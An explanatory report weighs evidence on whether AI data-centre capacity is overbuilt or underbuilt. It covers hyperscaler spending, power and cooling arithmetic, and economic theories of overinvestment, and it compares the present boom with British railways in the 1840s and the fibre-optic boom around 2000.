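# Is AI Data-Centre Capacity Overbuilt or Underbuilt? The Evidence, and the Limits Set by Energy, Water and Permits

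## What "overbuilt" and "underbuilt" mean for AI data centres

An AI data centre is a building or campus that houses thousands of processors made for training and running artificial-intelligence models, along with their electrical and cooling equipment. Analysts disagree about whether companies are building too many of these sites or too few. In *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers*, MacCarthy (2026) acknowledges a shortage today but calls it temporary. He expects companies to build more than their customers' demand can support, as earlier investors did with railways and internet cables, and a painful contraction to follow. McKinsey's *Powering AI*, a 2026 article on the American market, concludes nearly the opposite, that an excess of data centres is unlikely, a shortage of electricity is likely, and power companies run more risk of building too little than too much. Both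 sources call for some caution, because McKinsey is a consulting firm with clients in the industries it describes and MacCarthy's article is an opinion piece that relies on other people's estimates.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, the biggest of the companies known as hyperscalers, expect to spend $720–740 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, according to a tally of their October guidance in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent more than $210 billion of it between July and September, 84% more than a year before. The research firm TrendForce puts the 2026 total at $957 billion for these four plus Oracle and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, as Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports. Some of this spending has little to do with AI. Of the $79 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, about $51 billion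 went to its cloud business.

### Gigawatts, IT load and chips

The industry measures capacity in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* equates one gigawatt to the power drawn by roughly a million American homes. A gigawatt is a rate of electricity use, so a site that draws one gigawatt around the clock uses 8.76 terawatt-hours in a year. The unit measures the electricity going into a site, not the computing it produces.

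A data centre's capacity in gigawatts can mean either its IT load or its total site power. IT load is the power that the computers draw, including storage and networking. Total site power adds cooling and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of total power to IT load, so a site with an IT load of 100 megawatts (MW) and a PUE of 1.3 draws 130 MW. Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, assumes a PUE of 1.3 for generative-AI sites, against a global average of around 1.6. The difference is mostly cooling. In a breakdown by the bank MUFG (2026), cooling takes 30–35% of a conventional site's power, and servers, storage and networking together take a little over 60%. The newest Nvidia chips are cooled by liquid piped directly to the chip, which removes heat more efficiently than air. MUFG expects more than 90% of the power at sites built for these chips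 to reach the computers, which would put PUE at about 1.1. A one-gigawatt grid connection can supply 625 MW of computers at a PUE of 1.6 and 909 MW at 1.1, or 45% more.

IT load and total power are easy to confuse. McKinsey's article gives two almost identical numbers for 2030. One, 121 GW, is the IT load of all American data centres, old and new. The other, about 120 GW, is the total power that the new ones alone would need to support 84 GW of new IT load.

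To get from chips to megawatts, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, uses a short formula:

site power = rated power of one chip × number of chips × system overhead × PUE

System overhead covers everything in the computer halls apart from the AI chips: ordinary processors, network switches, storage. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of a few years ago, has a rating of 700 watts. A server with eight of them draws 10.2 kilowatts (kW), according to the teaching text *Power, Cooling & Energy*, while the eight chips account for only 5.6 kW, so the overhead factor is 1.82. The B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, has a rating of 1,000 watts, and a rack that holds 72 Blackwell chips draws 120 kW, or about 1.67 kW for each chip. For 100,000 chips and a PUE of 1.3, the sums come out like this:

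| 100,000 chips | H100 | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 70 MW | 100 MW |
| IT load | 127 MW | 167 MW |
| Total site power | 166 MW | 217 MW |

A one-gigawatt site would therefore hold about 460,000 Blackwell chips. These figures are estimates, and Epoch AI elsewhere multiplies Blackwell chip power by 2.5 to get site power, which raises the 217 MW to 250 MW. The formula also uses rated power, the most a chip is designed to draw, so it describes a site where every chip runs at full power at once. Actual consumption is lower and varies with the work, so Uptime Institute warns against reading its consumption figures as design capacity.

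The table also shows why gigawatts are a poor guide to computing. The Blackwell site draws about 31% more power than the H100 site for the same number of chips, so it does more computing per watt only if each new chip does more than 1.31 times the work of an old one. Past generations have easily made gains of this kind. MUFG's chart shows the power rating of Nvidia's chips rising from 225 watts for the K10, early in the last decade, to 700 watts for the H100, and the work each chip does has risen much faster. An operator can therefore increase its computing without any new power by replacing old chips with new ones. McKinsey expects more of this after 2030, with replacement taking the place of some new construction. Any forecast of the gigawatts AI will need includes an assumption about how quickly chips improve, even if the forecaster doesn't state it.

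### From announcement to power

Large figures for planned capacity usually combine projects at very different stages. An announced project may have no land or power. A project in an interconnection queue is waiting for a utility or grid operator to study and approve its connection request. A contracted project has a signed agreement for power or with a tenant. Construction comes next, and then the site is energised, meaning it has power and can run. The order can vary. Some developers buy land and start building without a tenant, and others sign a tenant years before they have electricity.

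McKinsey finds that requests from large users in American queues for power total nine times the new demand it expects from data centres by 2030. Even counting only contracted projects and those likely to move ahead within twelve months, the total is twice its forecast. Developers ask several utilities for the same power to see which can deliver first, and some small firms join the queue mainly so that they can sell the project to a bigger company. MacCarthy calls the results "phantom" data centres. In Ohio, requests in American Electric Power's pipeline fell from 30.0 GW to 5.64 GW after the utility introduced a special tariff for very large customers. Most of the lost 24 GW was probably never going to be built, but a stricter tariff can also deter real projects with weak financing, and the drop alone doesn't show how many of the lost projects were real.

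A long queue is therefore poor evidence of either a coming glut or strong demand. Contracts are better evidence, but the capacity they cover may not arrive for years. Meta has agreed to lease data centres in Texas from 2028 and in Louisiana from 2029, so those deals add nothing to supply in 2027. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the September quarter (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*), although it had forecast more than $50 billion. In October it also cut its guidance for the year by $5 billion, which Fitzgerald attributes to late deliveries of capacity from outside suppliers. Without that explanation, the cut would look like a sign that Microsoft wanted less capacity.

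### Layers that age at different speeds

A data centre combines several investments that wear out at different speeds. Fitzgerald quotes Alphabet, Google's parent company, telling investors in October that its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years and its data centres seven to 40 years. The low end presumably applies to fittings and the high end to the structure. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure that quarter went to the short-lived equipment. Power stations last much longer. McKinsey assumes a coal plant lasts 65 years, in which time an operator that replaced its chips every six years would buy eleven sets.

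The useful lives of chips and buildings are accounting estimates that companies choose. Suppose a company buys $30 billion of servers. Spread over six years, the cost is $5 billion a year. If competitors' newer chips make the servers uneconomic after three years, the true cost was $10 billion a year, twice what the company reported. Critics and defenders of the boom disagree most about how long the servers will stay economic.

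Changing an accounting estimate can also change the headline spending total. In July Microsoft lengthened the assumed life of its data-centre buildings from 15 to 25 years. According to Fortune (2026), its expected capital spending for 2026 then fell from $190 billion to $175 billion, though its actual investment did not change. The assumed life matters because accountants treat a lease that covers most of an asset's life much like a purchase, while a shorter lease can count as ordinary rent. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one. On the old basis, the four companies' total for 2026 would be about $15 billion higher.

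How long a glut lasts depends on whether the surplus is in chips, buildings or power generation. Surplus chips lose their value in a few years, whether or not anyone uses them. A surplus building can house the next generation of chips if it can power and cool them, but many older buildings cannot. A rack in a general-purpose data centre typically draws around 10 kW, about a twelfth of what the Blackwell rack needs. Surplus generation has the best prospects. McKinsey points out that the optical fibre laid around 2000 could only carry data, whereas a power station can supply anyone on the grid. It expects 50–75 GW of ageing American coal and gas plants to close by 2030, which would leave a gap for spare power stations to fill even if AI demand slowed.

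That argument is sound for power stations on the grid, but weaker for the line and substation that a utility builds to reach a single campus. MacCarthy is referring to these when he writes of "stranded" facilities, meaning equipment that can no longer earn back its cost. He thinks regulators know how to keep that cost off household bills. They may not do so in practice, and a particular line can have no customer even when power is in short supply overall.

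### Three kinds of excess

People who call AI data centres overbuilt may mean that utilisation, the share of installed capacity doing paid or useful work, is low. According to interface's *From Chips to Grids*, a study of AI's demand for electricity in Europe, clusters shared by several clients often run at only 30–40% utilisation. Cooling, networking and power conversion keep running when computers are idle, and a half-idle site can still report a good PUE because PUE does not measure how heavily the computers are used. But idle machines may already be sold, as when a customer reserves a thousand chips for a year and pays for all of them but uses them for only a third of the hours. This is wasteful and suggests that the same chips could serve more users, but the owner has no unsold capacity.

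"Overbuilt" may also mean that the machines run but do not earn back their cost. Once a company has bought its chips, it loses less by running them than by switching them off, as long as the price it charges is above the cost of electricity and upkeep. Prices can therefore fall a long way before anyone switches off, so data centres may be full while their investors lose money. MacCarthy's prediction is closest to this meaning, since he is talking about more investment than customer demand can support. This meaning also suggests the most useful definition for the industry as a whole, which is that capacity is overbuilt when there is more of it than users will pay for at prices that cover its cost, and underbuilt when there is less. By that definition, a busy data centre is weak evidence, and the test is whether revenue covers cost over the real life of the equipment.

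The remaining possibility is that one layer has grown faster than another. A region might have powered buildings for 500 MW of computers but only enough chips for 300 MW. It would have empty halls even while customers struggled to rent chips. If it instead had chips for 500 MW and powered buildings for 300 MW, the surplus chips would age in a warehouse while their owner waited for a substation. A chip with a six-year life that waits two years for power loses a third of that life. Which layer is scarce now is in dispute. MacCarthy describes soaring prices and shortages of chips, especially memory chips. McKinsey agrees that requests for power often outpace the supply of chips, but thinks power may eventually prove the scarcest resource.

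### When, and where

MacCarthy's claims of a shortage now and a glut later are consistent because they refer to different periods. He cites an estimate by Morgan Stanley, a bank that arranges finance for data centres, that demand will exceed the new capacity coming online in both 2027 and 2028. That estimate is compatible with a glut in 2030. McKinsey regards growth in demand as fairly certain until 2030, but its scenarios diverge afterwards, when it allows for slower adoption and saturated demand for chips. The two positions therefore overlap more than their conclusions suggest. A market that is tight until 2028 and has too much capacity in the early 2030s would fit MacCarthy's account and most of McKinsey's. They disagree about what happens after the shortage, and even good evidence from today's market bears on that only indirectly.

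Location matters mainly because of electricity. McKinsey expects new demand to concentrate in Northern Virginia, Phoenix, Louisiana and parts of Texas, and finds that some mid-Atlantic, Gulf and Midwestern states have almost no spare generating capacity. Building a new high-voltage line often takes more than a decade, so a surplus in one region can do little to help another within the life of a chip. A national total can therefore look balanced even when Virginia lacks power and a campus in another state lacks tenants. McKinsey's gigawatt figures also cover only the US while Morgan Stanley's are global, so one set can show a shortage and the other a surplus, and both can be correct.

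## Why an industry builds too much or too little: economic theory

An industry can end up with too much capacity even when every company in it has sensible reasons to build, and it can also end up with too little. Economists have described several ways either can happen. Most of their models are older than the AI boom and concern ships, telephone networks or printers, so some fit data centres better than others.

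### Builders who overlook one another

Construction takes time, and everyone who might build sees the same high prices. In *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, Greenwood and Hanson (2015) studied dry bulk shipping, which carries cargoes such as grain, coal and iron ore. When ships were earning well, used ships were expensive and owners ordered many new ones, but later returns were low. Owners who forecast well would have seen that the ships on order would lower freight rates, and would have paid less for ships. Greenwood and Hanson argue that owners expect a jump in demand to last longer than it does, and partly ignore how many ships their competitors will order in response.

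Suppose trade grows enough to employ 20 more ships, and 40 owners each order one, expecting most of the others to hold back. Each order is reasonable if that expectation is right. When all 40 ships arrive, freight rates fall for old and new ships alike.

Shipowners overpaid even though they could easily find out what their rivals had ordered. Companies building data centres can also see their rivals' plans, because the hyperscalers announce their spending plans every quarter. If AI companies make the same mistake as the shipowners, high prices for computing today could lead to poor returns on the capacity that those prices attract.

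Slow delivery makes the swings larger, even when buyers forecast correctly. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, proved this for a shop that restocks from a supplier. Demand in each period depends partly on demand in the period before, so high sales in one period raise the forecast for later ones, and the shop orders enough to meet the higher forecast over the whole delivery time. If half of any departure from average demand carries over into the next period, then by their formula the variance of orders is 1.75 times the variance of sales when delivery is immediate and 2.8 times when it takes three periods.

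### Finding the limit by reaching it

Nobody knows how large the market for AI computing will become. Zeira (1997), in *Informational overshooting, booms, and crashes*, shows that this kind of uncertainty can produce a boom and a crash even if investors use all the available information correctly. In his simplest case, a company's dividend grows at a steady rate until some unknown date and then stays level. As growth continues, investors rule out the early stopping dates and expect a later one, so the share price climbs. When growth stops, the share price drops even though the dividend has not fallen, because investors had been paying for further growth that they now know will not come.

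If growth is equally likely to end at any moment, Zeira's equation for the price reduces to a simple ratio:

price just before the stop ÷ price just after = (r + λ) ÷ (r + λ − a)

Here *a* is the growth rate of the dividend, *r* is the interest rate and *λ* is the yearly rate at which growth ends. With growth of 10%, interest of 5% and a *λ* of 20%, the ratio is 0.25 ÷ 0.15, or 1.67, and the shares lose 40% of their value when growth stops.

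Zeira then applies the idea to productive capacity. Firms add capital as fast as they can until they reach a ceiling, beyond which more capital produces nothing. They stop building there, so share prices overshoot but capacity does not. A crash in AI shares would therefore be weak evidence that the data centres were surplus.

In Barbarino and Jovanovic's *Shakeouts and Market Crashes* (2004), capacity also overshoots demand. Customers pay a fixed price per unit, up to a number of units that nobody knows. Every period, companies add capacity that they cannot later undo. As long as all of it sells, they learn only that the market is at least as big as what they have built. Eventually capacity passes the limit, the price collapses, and the surplus is worth only its scrap value.

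The model produces a long, accelerating boom when building costs more the faster the industry expands, and when each further addition carries less risk as the market grows. Risk falls in this way if most new markets stay small and a few become enormous, because a market that has already grown large is probably one of the few. Investment then rises every period until the crash, so the largest additions come just before it. Barbarino and Jovanovic fitted the model to American telecoms from 1971. In the distribution of market sizes they used, the chance that demand will absorb a doubling of capacity is about two in three, whatever the industry's current size. An addition of fixed size therefore becomes safer as the industry grows. Ten more units have a 95% chance of finding buyers when the industry has 100, and a 97% chance when it has 200.

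They conclude that telecom capacity grew "not too fast but too slow". A company that builds shows everyone how large the market is but pays for the discovery alone, so companies together explore less than they should. This conclusion comes more from the structure of the model than from the telecom data. The simulated industry also grew more slowly than the real one in the late 1990s, the period that critics of the telecom boom have in mind. Learning about demand may explain much of that boom but not all of its final rush.

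*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) applies theories of this kind to each layer of the AI industry. Wang and Chen find that the largest public infrastructure companies have solid revenue, while valuations are more fragile among private model developers, application firms with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects. Their conclusion is "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". It is based on a review of published evidence and concerns company valuations, which can be too high even when every chip is in use.

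### Taking customers from rivals

Some of a new cloud provider's customers would otherwise have bought from an existing one. The newcomer counts all their payments as income, but society gains only the service that would not have existed without it. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, call this "business stealing". They show that it leads to too many firms when each must pay a fixed cost to enter, prices stay above the cost of producing one more unit, and existing firms sell less as new ones arrive. The effect of one more entrant is

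change in welfare = the entrant's profit + (price − marginal cost) × change in existing firms' total output

The last term is negative, so an entrant that only just breaks even leaves society worse off.

The bias can be large. In Mankiw and Whinston's example with straight-line demand, seven firms enter a market where three would be best, and 26 enter where eight would be best. Having seven firms instead of three raises total output by only a sixth but more than doubles total fixed costs. The waste is 7.8% of the most the market could have been worth to buyers and sellers together. With 26 firms instead of eight, it is 3.8%.

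An industry like this has paid for the same things more times than it needed to, but it is not overbuilt in the sense of having capacity that fails to earn its cost, because every firm breaks even. In AI the closest match is probably model training, where several companies each spend heavily, and fill data centres, to compete for overlapping customers. The match is weaker for companies that rent out standard chips at the going rate, because Mankiw and Whinston find no bias when firms have no influence over price.

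However, too few developers may enter if customers value having several models to choose from, because a new developer then creates benefits that it cannot charge for. *Free entry versus socially optimal entry* (2014) extends the original result to a wider range of production costs and proves that too few firms enter when a newcomer increases its rivals' sales. That could happen in AI if a popular new product persuades people to try the technology and they then buy from a rival.

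### The value of waiting

A company that makes an irreversible investment early gives up the chance to see what happens first. The economists Dixit and Pindyck developed this idea in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), treating an opportunity to invest like a financial option, which its owner may use now or keep.

A hypothetical data centre costs $10 billion to build. It will be worth $16 billion if demand holds up and $6 billion if it does not. The two outcomes are equally likely, and it will be clear in a year which has happened. The average value is $11 billion, so building today has an expected profit of $1 billion. A company that waits and builds only if demand holds up makes $6 billion half the time and nothing otherwise. That averages $3 billion, or about $2.7 billion in today's money at 10% interest. Waiting is therefore worth $1.7 billion more than building today, even though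 building today is profitable on average.

The calculation leaves out what the data centre would have earned in its first year. If a shortage made that year worth more than $1.7 billion, the company should build now. Waiting is also worth less in any crowded market, because a competitor might take the customer or the grid connection in the meantime.

Pindyck found that, under moderate uncertainty, a firm that cannot reverse its decision to build should choose much less capacity than one that can. Much of the firm's value then lies in the possibility of growing later. If data-centre companies followed this advice, they would tend to leave the market short of capacity for a time, and prices would be high.

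Companies can also invest in stages, starting with land and a grid connection, then the building, and finally the chips. Servers and networking take most of the money, so a company that finishes a building but postpones the chips keeps most of its budget uncommitted. It still pays for the empty building, and it may have to wait behind other buyers when it orders the chips.

### Orders in a shortage

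When a product is scarce, buyers have a reason to order more than they want. In a model by Lee and colleagues, retailers place orders before knowing how much a manufacturer will produce, and the manufacturer divides its output in proportion to those orders. The researchers prove that in equilibrium every retailer orders at least as much as it would if supply were unlimited, and normally more.

Suppose four cloud companies each need 100,000 AI chips, and the supplier has 200,000 to divide in proportion to orders. If all four order what they need, each gets 50,000. If one orders 200,000, it gets 80,000 and the others get 40,000 each. If the others then double their orders too, each company is back to 50,000, but the supplier now has orders for 800,000 chips when the companies need only 400,000.

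*The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, the same economists' second 1997 article, describes real cases. During memory-chip shortages in the 1980s, buyers placed duplicate orders with several suppliers, bought from the first that could deliver and cancelled the rest. Hewlett-Packard rationed its LaserJet III printer, and many resellers cancelled their orders once the rationing ended. The company lost millions of dollars on excess stock and unnecessary capacity. Data-centre developers who ask several utilities for the same power are doing much the same as the chip buyers.

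Orders become more exaggerated along a chain of suppliers. If a manufacturer runs short, its wholesalers inflate their orders, and retailers who fear that the wholesalers will run short inflate theirs. This could happen at several points in the AI supply chain, because an AI developer rents from a cloud company, which buys from a chip designer, which needs memory from another manufacturer. Lee and colleagues warn that orders placed in a shortage can have "little or even negative informational value" for a supplier planning its capacity. In an opinion piece, *The AI infrastructure paradox*, Forss (2026) likewise calls announced demand a poor guide for lasting investment.

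Inflated orders can also lead to too little building if suppliers stop believing them. IBM planned too cautiously for its popular Aptiva model, which some analysts attributed to the surplus computers it had been left with the year before. Resellers who feared a shortage then raised their orders, and IBM could not tell how much of the increase reflected real demand.

Some contracts make orders more trustworthy. General Motors allocated scarce cars according to each dealer's past sales, so dealers gained nothing by asking for more. Other suppliers let a buyer change its forecast by at most 30%, and later by 15%, before the order becomes binding. An AI company's order is better evidence of demand when it would be expensive to cancel.

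### Does too little capacity cost more than too much?

Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, argued for building ahead of demand when he told investors in July 2024 that underinvesting was a much greater risk for Google than overinvesting, partly because the company could find other uses for spare infrastructure.

For a single company the logic is sound, and economists have a formula for it. A newspaper seller must choose how many copies to stock before knowing the demand. If each missed sale costs *p* and each unsold copy costs *h*, the seller should stock enough to meet demand with probability *p* ÷ (*p* + *h*). Lee and colleagues use this rule as the benchmark for an honest order. If each missing gigawatt costs a cloud company $10 billion and each surplus one costs $5 billion, it should build enough to meet demand in two out of three possible futures. If each missing gigawatt costs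 $95 billion, because the company fears losing its place in the industry, it should build enough for 95% of them.

Much of the business one company loses by running short goes to its competitors. If rivals pick up $7 billion of the $10 billion, the companies together lose only $3 billion, and the capacity that maximises their combined profits would meet demand in just 37.5% of possible futures. But each company maximises its own profits by building enough for two in three, so together they build far more than the level that maximises their combined profits.

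The cost of a surplus may also be higher than any one company assumes. Google can use spare machines for its own search and advertising, or rent them to a company that is short. Renting them out works if only Google misjudged its demand, but if demand for AI disappoints everywhere, all the cloud companies will be trying to rent out spare machines at once. If that doubles the cost of a surplus gigawatt to $10 billion, the company's own target falls from 67% to 50%. Most of the equipment Pichai wants to reuse is also short-lived, which leaves little time to find another use for it. The case is weaker still for a neocloud with large debts and no other business to fall back on.

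When a glut lowers prices, the people and companies that use AI gain part of what investors lose, so extra capacity is not a pure loss to society.

### A worked example

Several of these mechanisms combine when building is slow and demand growth changes. In an invented example, demand for AI computing is 100 GW today and capacity matches it. Builders expect demand to grow 40% a year, and a new site takes three years, so they plan for 100 × 1.4³, or 274 GW. Demand instead grows 15% a year and reaches only 152 GW in year three, which leaves utilisation at 55%. If growth stays at 15%, demand takes another 4.2 years to reach 274 GW, which is most of the six-year life that companies assume for their chips.

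Shortages of power or equipment could prevent part of the construction, so that only 60% of the planned addition is built and capacity reaches 205 GW. Or they could delay construction, so that capacity reaches the full 274 GW in year five.

| | Full plan on time | 60% of the addition | Full plan two years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 274 GW in year 3 | 205 GW in year 3 | 274 GW in year 5 |
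| Demand then, at 15% growth | 152 GW | 152 GW | 201 GW |
| Utilisation | 55% | 74% | 73% |
| Years for demand to catch up | 4.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Demand then, at 40% growth | 274 GW | 274 GW | 538 GW |
| Demand left unserved | none | 25% | 49% |

Building only 60% of the addition makes capacity just a quarter smaller, but if growth slows, it reduces the total idle capacity over the whole glut from about 283 gigawatt-years to 59. If growth stays at 40%, however, a quarter of demand goes unserved.

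Delay, by contrast, shortens the glut but creates a shortage before it. Demand catches up with 274 GW a little after year seven whether the capacity arrives in year three or year five, so the delay removes only the two years in which the most capacity would have been idle. If capacity stays at 100 GW until year five, a third of demand goes unserved in year three and half just before the new sites open, even at the slower growth rate. Once the new sites open, more than a quarter of capacity would be idle.

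The outcome also depends on what companies do during the delay. Chips bought on the original schedule would age in storage. Companies that waited to buy could get newer chips and, after seeing growth slow, cancel part of the plan. The table shows the case in which they cancel nothing.

The example also leaves out prices. In a real glut, owners would cut prices and attract more users, so utilisation would be higher than 55%. But they would earn less on all 274 GW, not only on the 122 GW that is idle in the example.

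The overshoot depends on three numbers:

planned capacity ÷ actual demand = ((1 + expected growth) ÷ (1 + actual growth))^years to build

If sites took one year to build, demand would take 1.4 years to catch up with capacity. If they took three years but growth slowed to 25% instead of 15%, utilisation would be 71% and demand would catch up in 1.5 years. The formula doesn't include the date of the slowdown, so if builders renew their plans every year, a slowdown that begins two years later would still leave utilisation at 55%. Capacity and demand would both be nearly twice as large, at 538 GW and 298 GW.

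Economists can calculate the effects of a slowdown, but they have to assume its size and date, and a long boom does not reveal either. Barbarino and Jovanovic compared a market that might grow without limit with one that has a distant ceiling, and found that companies build at almost the same pace in both. Until the ceiling is near, all the capacity sells in either case.

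## What earlier infrastructure booms show

Earlier booms provide figures for how far an industry can overbuild and how long the surplus lasts. Historians have good records of British railways in the 1840s, American fibre-optic cable around 2000, and American power stations, which investors have overbuilt twice. How long users took to fill the surplus matters most for AI, because cloud companies expect their chips to last only about six years.

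### British railways in the 1840s

In *Are bubbles good, actually?*, three people who study bubbles, William Quinn, John Turner and Andrew Odlyzko, gave Harford (2025) a less cheerful view of Britain's railway boom than the popular one, in which investors lost their money but the country got its railways.

By 1843, about 2,000 miles of railway already joined almost all of England's major cities. A new railway needed an act of Parliament, because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. Parliament authorised 91 miles in 1843. Then good harvests, cheap credit and rising dividends attracted promoters, and the annual total rose to 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, according to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010).

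Between 1844 and 1848 Parliament authorised about 9,800 miles of railway. By 1852 the network had grown by about 5,300 miles, so companies had built a little over half of what they had permission to build. (Odlyzko's figure of about 60% appears to count the 2,000 miles open before the boom.) Legal permission was a poor guide to how much would be built, much as requests for grid connections are now.

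British railway share prices peaked in July 1845 and had fallen 64% by October 1849. Construction spending peaked two years after share prices, at £44 million in 1847, and in 1850 it was still as high as in 1845. Companies had already spent so much that finishing a line for a small return was better than abandoning it for nothing. A fall in AI shares might also take years to reduce the number of data centres under construction.

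Odlyzko's figures show that traffic grew quickly but track grew faster:

| | 1845 | 1848 | 1850 | 1856 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles open | 2,441 | 5,345 | 6,621 | 8,707 |
| Revenue | £6.1m | £9.8m | £12.7m | £22.0m |
| Revenue per mile | £2,499 | £1,833 | £1,918 | £2,527 |
| Revenue per £100 invested | £6.90 | £4.80 | £5.20 | £7.20 |

British railway revenue doubled in five years, despite a financial panic and a recession, but investors still did badly. Revenue per mile did not regain its 1845 level until 1856. Campbell and Turner (2015) report in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* that dividends fell from 7.0% of the shares' face value in 1847 to 2.7% at the end of 1850, and had not come near their old peak again by 1870.

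Private individuals supplied nearly all the capital. Charlotte Brontë owned shares in the York and North Midland Railway that first sold for £50, rose to £120 and were worth £20 in late 1849. Campbell and Turner cite an estimate that in 1850 this railway earned 10.1% on the lines it had before the boom and lost 0.3% on the lines it added.

Some of the new track ran through thinly populated districts, and some competed with existing lines. Campbell and Turner used the stations and lines in the printed timetables of 1843 and 1850 to check, for each stretch of track, whether passengers could still reach their destinations if it closed. Passengers had no alternative route for 67% of the stretches in 1843, but for only 18% of those same stretches by 1850.

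Railway directors had some reason to expand when their rivals did. Campbell and Turner estimate that companies would have faced more competition if they had stood still while others built. They compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player makes the best choice for itself but all end up worse off. Larger companies also earned better returns in 1850, though the profit figures cover only 17 firms.

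Historians disagree about how foolish the railway investors were. Odlyzko thinks that by mid-1846 anyone could have worked out from published information that the railways as a whole would disappoint. *Myopic rationality in a Mania* (Campbell, 2012) finds that share prices correctly anticipated short-term changes in dividends but not longer-term ones. *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) concludes that few of the buyers were naive and that railway insiders did no better than other experienced investors. Expert investors therefore offer weak protection against a glut several years away.

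After the Panic of 1893, nearly 200 American railroads, with 41,000 miles of track, went into receivership, according to the encyclopedia article *The Railroads*. By 1895, bankrupt railroads held a third of the country's track mileage. The trains mostly kept running. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* (Hogendorn, 2004) cites the economist Arthur Hadley's 1885 observation that a failed railroad shed some of its debt and went on competing, so bankruptcy did little to reduce surplus capacity.

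### American fibre-optic networks, 1996 to 2002

The American telecoms boom began in 1997, after changes in technology and regulation made the market very hard to forecast (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003, *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*). Many executives and investors believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year.

Odlyzko, then at AT&T's research laboratories, found in *Internet growth* that traffic on the main American networks had roughly doubled each year since early 1997. It had doubled every three or four months only briefly, in 1995 and 1996. He also showed that the popular claim of continued growth at that pace was impossible. If traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994, it would have risen almost 17 million-fold by the end of 2000. Each of 500 million users would have needed about 1.5 million bits a second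 around the clock, when most had modems that could manage 28,000 and used them for less than an hour a day.

*off-topic* (2010), Odlyzko's message to a mailing list for network engineers, traces the claim to a 1998 white paper from the US Commerce Department, which attributed the figure to UUNET, a large internet carrier. Three days later Odlyzko added that UUNET's executives had mostly meant the capacity of their own network. One company's expansion had been mistaken for growth in overall demand.

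Forecasters then applied the internet's growth to the whole telephone system. At the end of 1997 the internet took up only 10% of the bandwidth on long-distance networks. Private company lines took 45% and were growing 40% a year, and voice calls took the other 45% and were growing 10%. Four years at those rates gives

0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 4.0

In his talk *What caused the telecom crash*, Odlyzko estimates that demand actually grew about fourfold over those four years. Meanwhile, carriers increased the length of fibre in the ground fivefold. The extra fibre alone would have created only a modest surplus, but engineers had also learned to send many colours of light down one fibre, each carrying its own data, which raised each fibre's capacity about 100 times. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500 times.

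Estimates of how much carriers used their fibre depend on what the estimator counted. *Is too much fiber not enough?* (Hardy, 2002) traces the famous 3% figure to the bank Merrill Lynch, which had estimated the average use of equipment already running. The same study found that carriers had lit about 35% of their fibres, meaning they had attached the lasers that send data. The consultancy TeleChoice found 22% of fibres lit on the main routes between 12 cities (Channel Futures, 2001). The research firm TeleGeography counted everything the cables could carry with the best equipment, and found only 1.3% of the potential capacity into Chicago lit, according to Laser Focus World.

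Even the 3% figure was less alarming than it looked, because carriers build for peak demand and Merrill Lynch put normal average use at only 15%. Its next report, using a different method, put the 2002 average at 10.7%.

Fibre makers used that number to predict a shortage. If peak traffic was ten times the average, they reasoned, carriers would need 107% of their capacity. Merrill Lynch put peak traffic at only five or six times the average, which lowers the requirement to 54–64%. The head of the Telecommunications Industry Association, a trade body, warned that some callers would soon get no dial tone. TeleChoice had also insisted, according to *Is Fiber Glut Real?*, that only three American routes had a glut, as had its client Williams Communications, which later filed for bankruptcy.

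Prices were a better guide. Gerena's *Beyond the Turmoil* reports that the price of a fast link between Los Angeles and New York fell from $1.8 million a year in 2000 to $194,000 in 2002. Prices on American long-haul routes fell another 55% in the year to 2004, according to Wired (2004), while internet traffic worldwide more than doubled.

More than 60 telecoms companies went bankrupt, and Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, says companies laid comparatively little new fibre for most of the following decade. Installation did not return to its 2000 level until 2011, when much of the old capacity was still unused. According to the Dallas Fed, an index of equipment makers' shares fell 86% between March 2000 and September 2001, a loss of $793 billion, compared with $113 billion for the long-distance carriers. One transatlantic cable that cost $850 million to build later sold for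 $18 million, according to Caslon Analytics, a small research site, and such low prices benefited the buyers and their customers.

Hogendorn doubts that the companies built too many routes. By 2001 the country had 19 national networks, but many had swapped or leased space along one another's routes. Counting only the routes that companies owned, he finds the equivalent of eight equal-sized competitors and concludes that only the swaps and leases were excessive. He says almost all 19 were bankrupt in 2002, although AT&T, Sprint, Qwest and Level 3 never filed. His argument concerns the number of routes, so it doesn't contradict Odlyzko's finding that each route could carry far more than anyone needed. The surplus was also confined to long-distance routes, and Gerena found that many rural areas still had no affordable fast connection.

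### Do faster chips work like better optics?

Better optics multiplied the capacity of cable already in the ground, and the owner paid only for new equipment at each end. In a data centre, the building corresponds to the cable and the chips to the equipment at each end. A faster AI chip raises the computing that a building and its power connection can support, but it does not improve the chips already installed.

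That makes a surplus of buildings possible even if demand for computing keeps growing. If chips did twice as much work per watt every two years, an operator that refitted a site after four years would get four times the computing from the same power. Optics improved 25 times as much over four years, so the effect on buildings should be milder. Replacing the chips also costs far more, relative to the building, than new optical equipment cost relative to the cable. Software improvements are a closer match to those in optics, because an AI company that halves the computing needed to answer a question can answer twice as many with the chips it already owns, at almost no cost.

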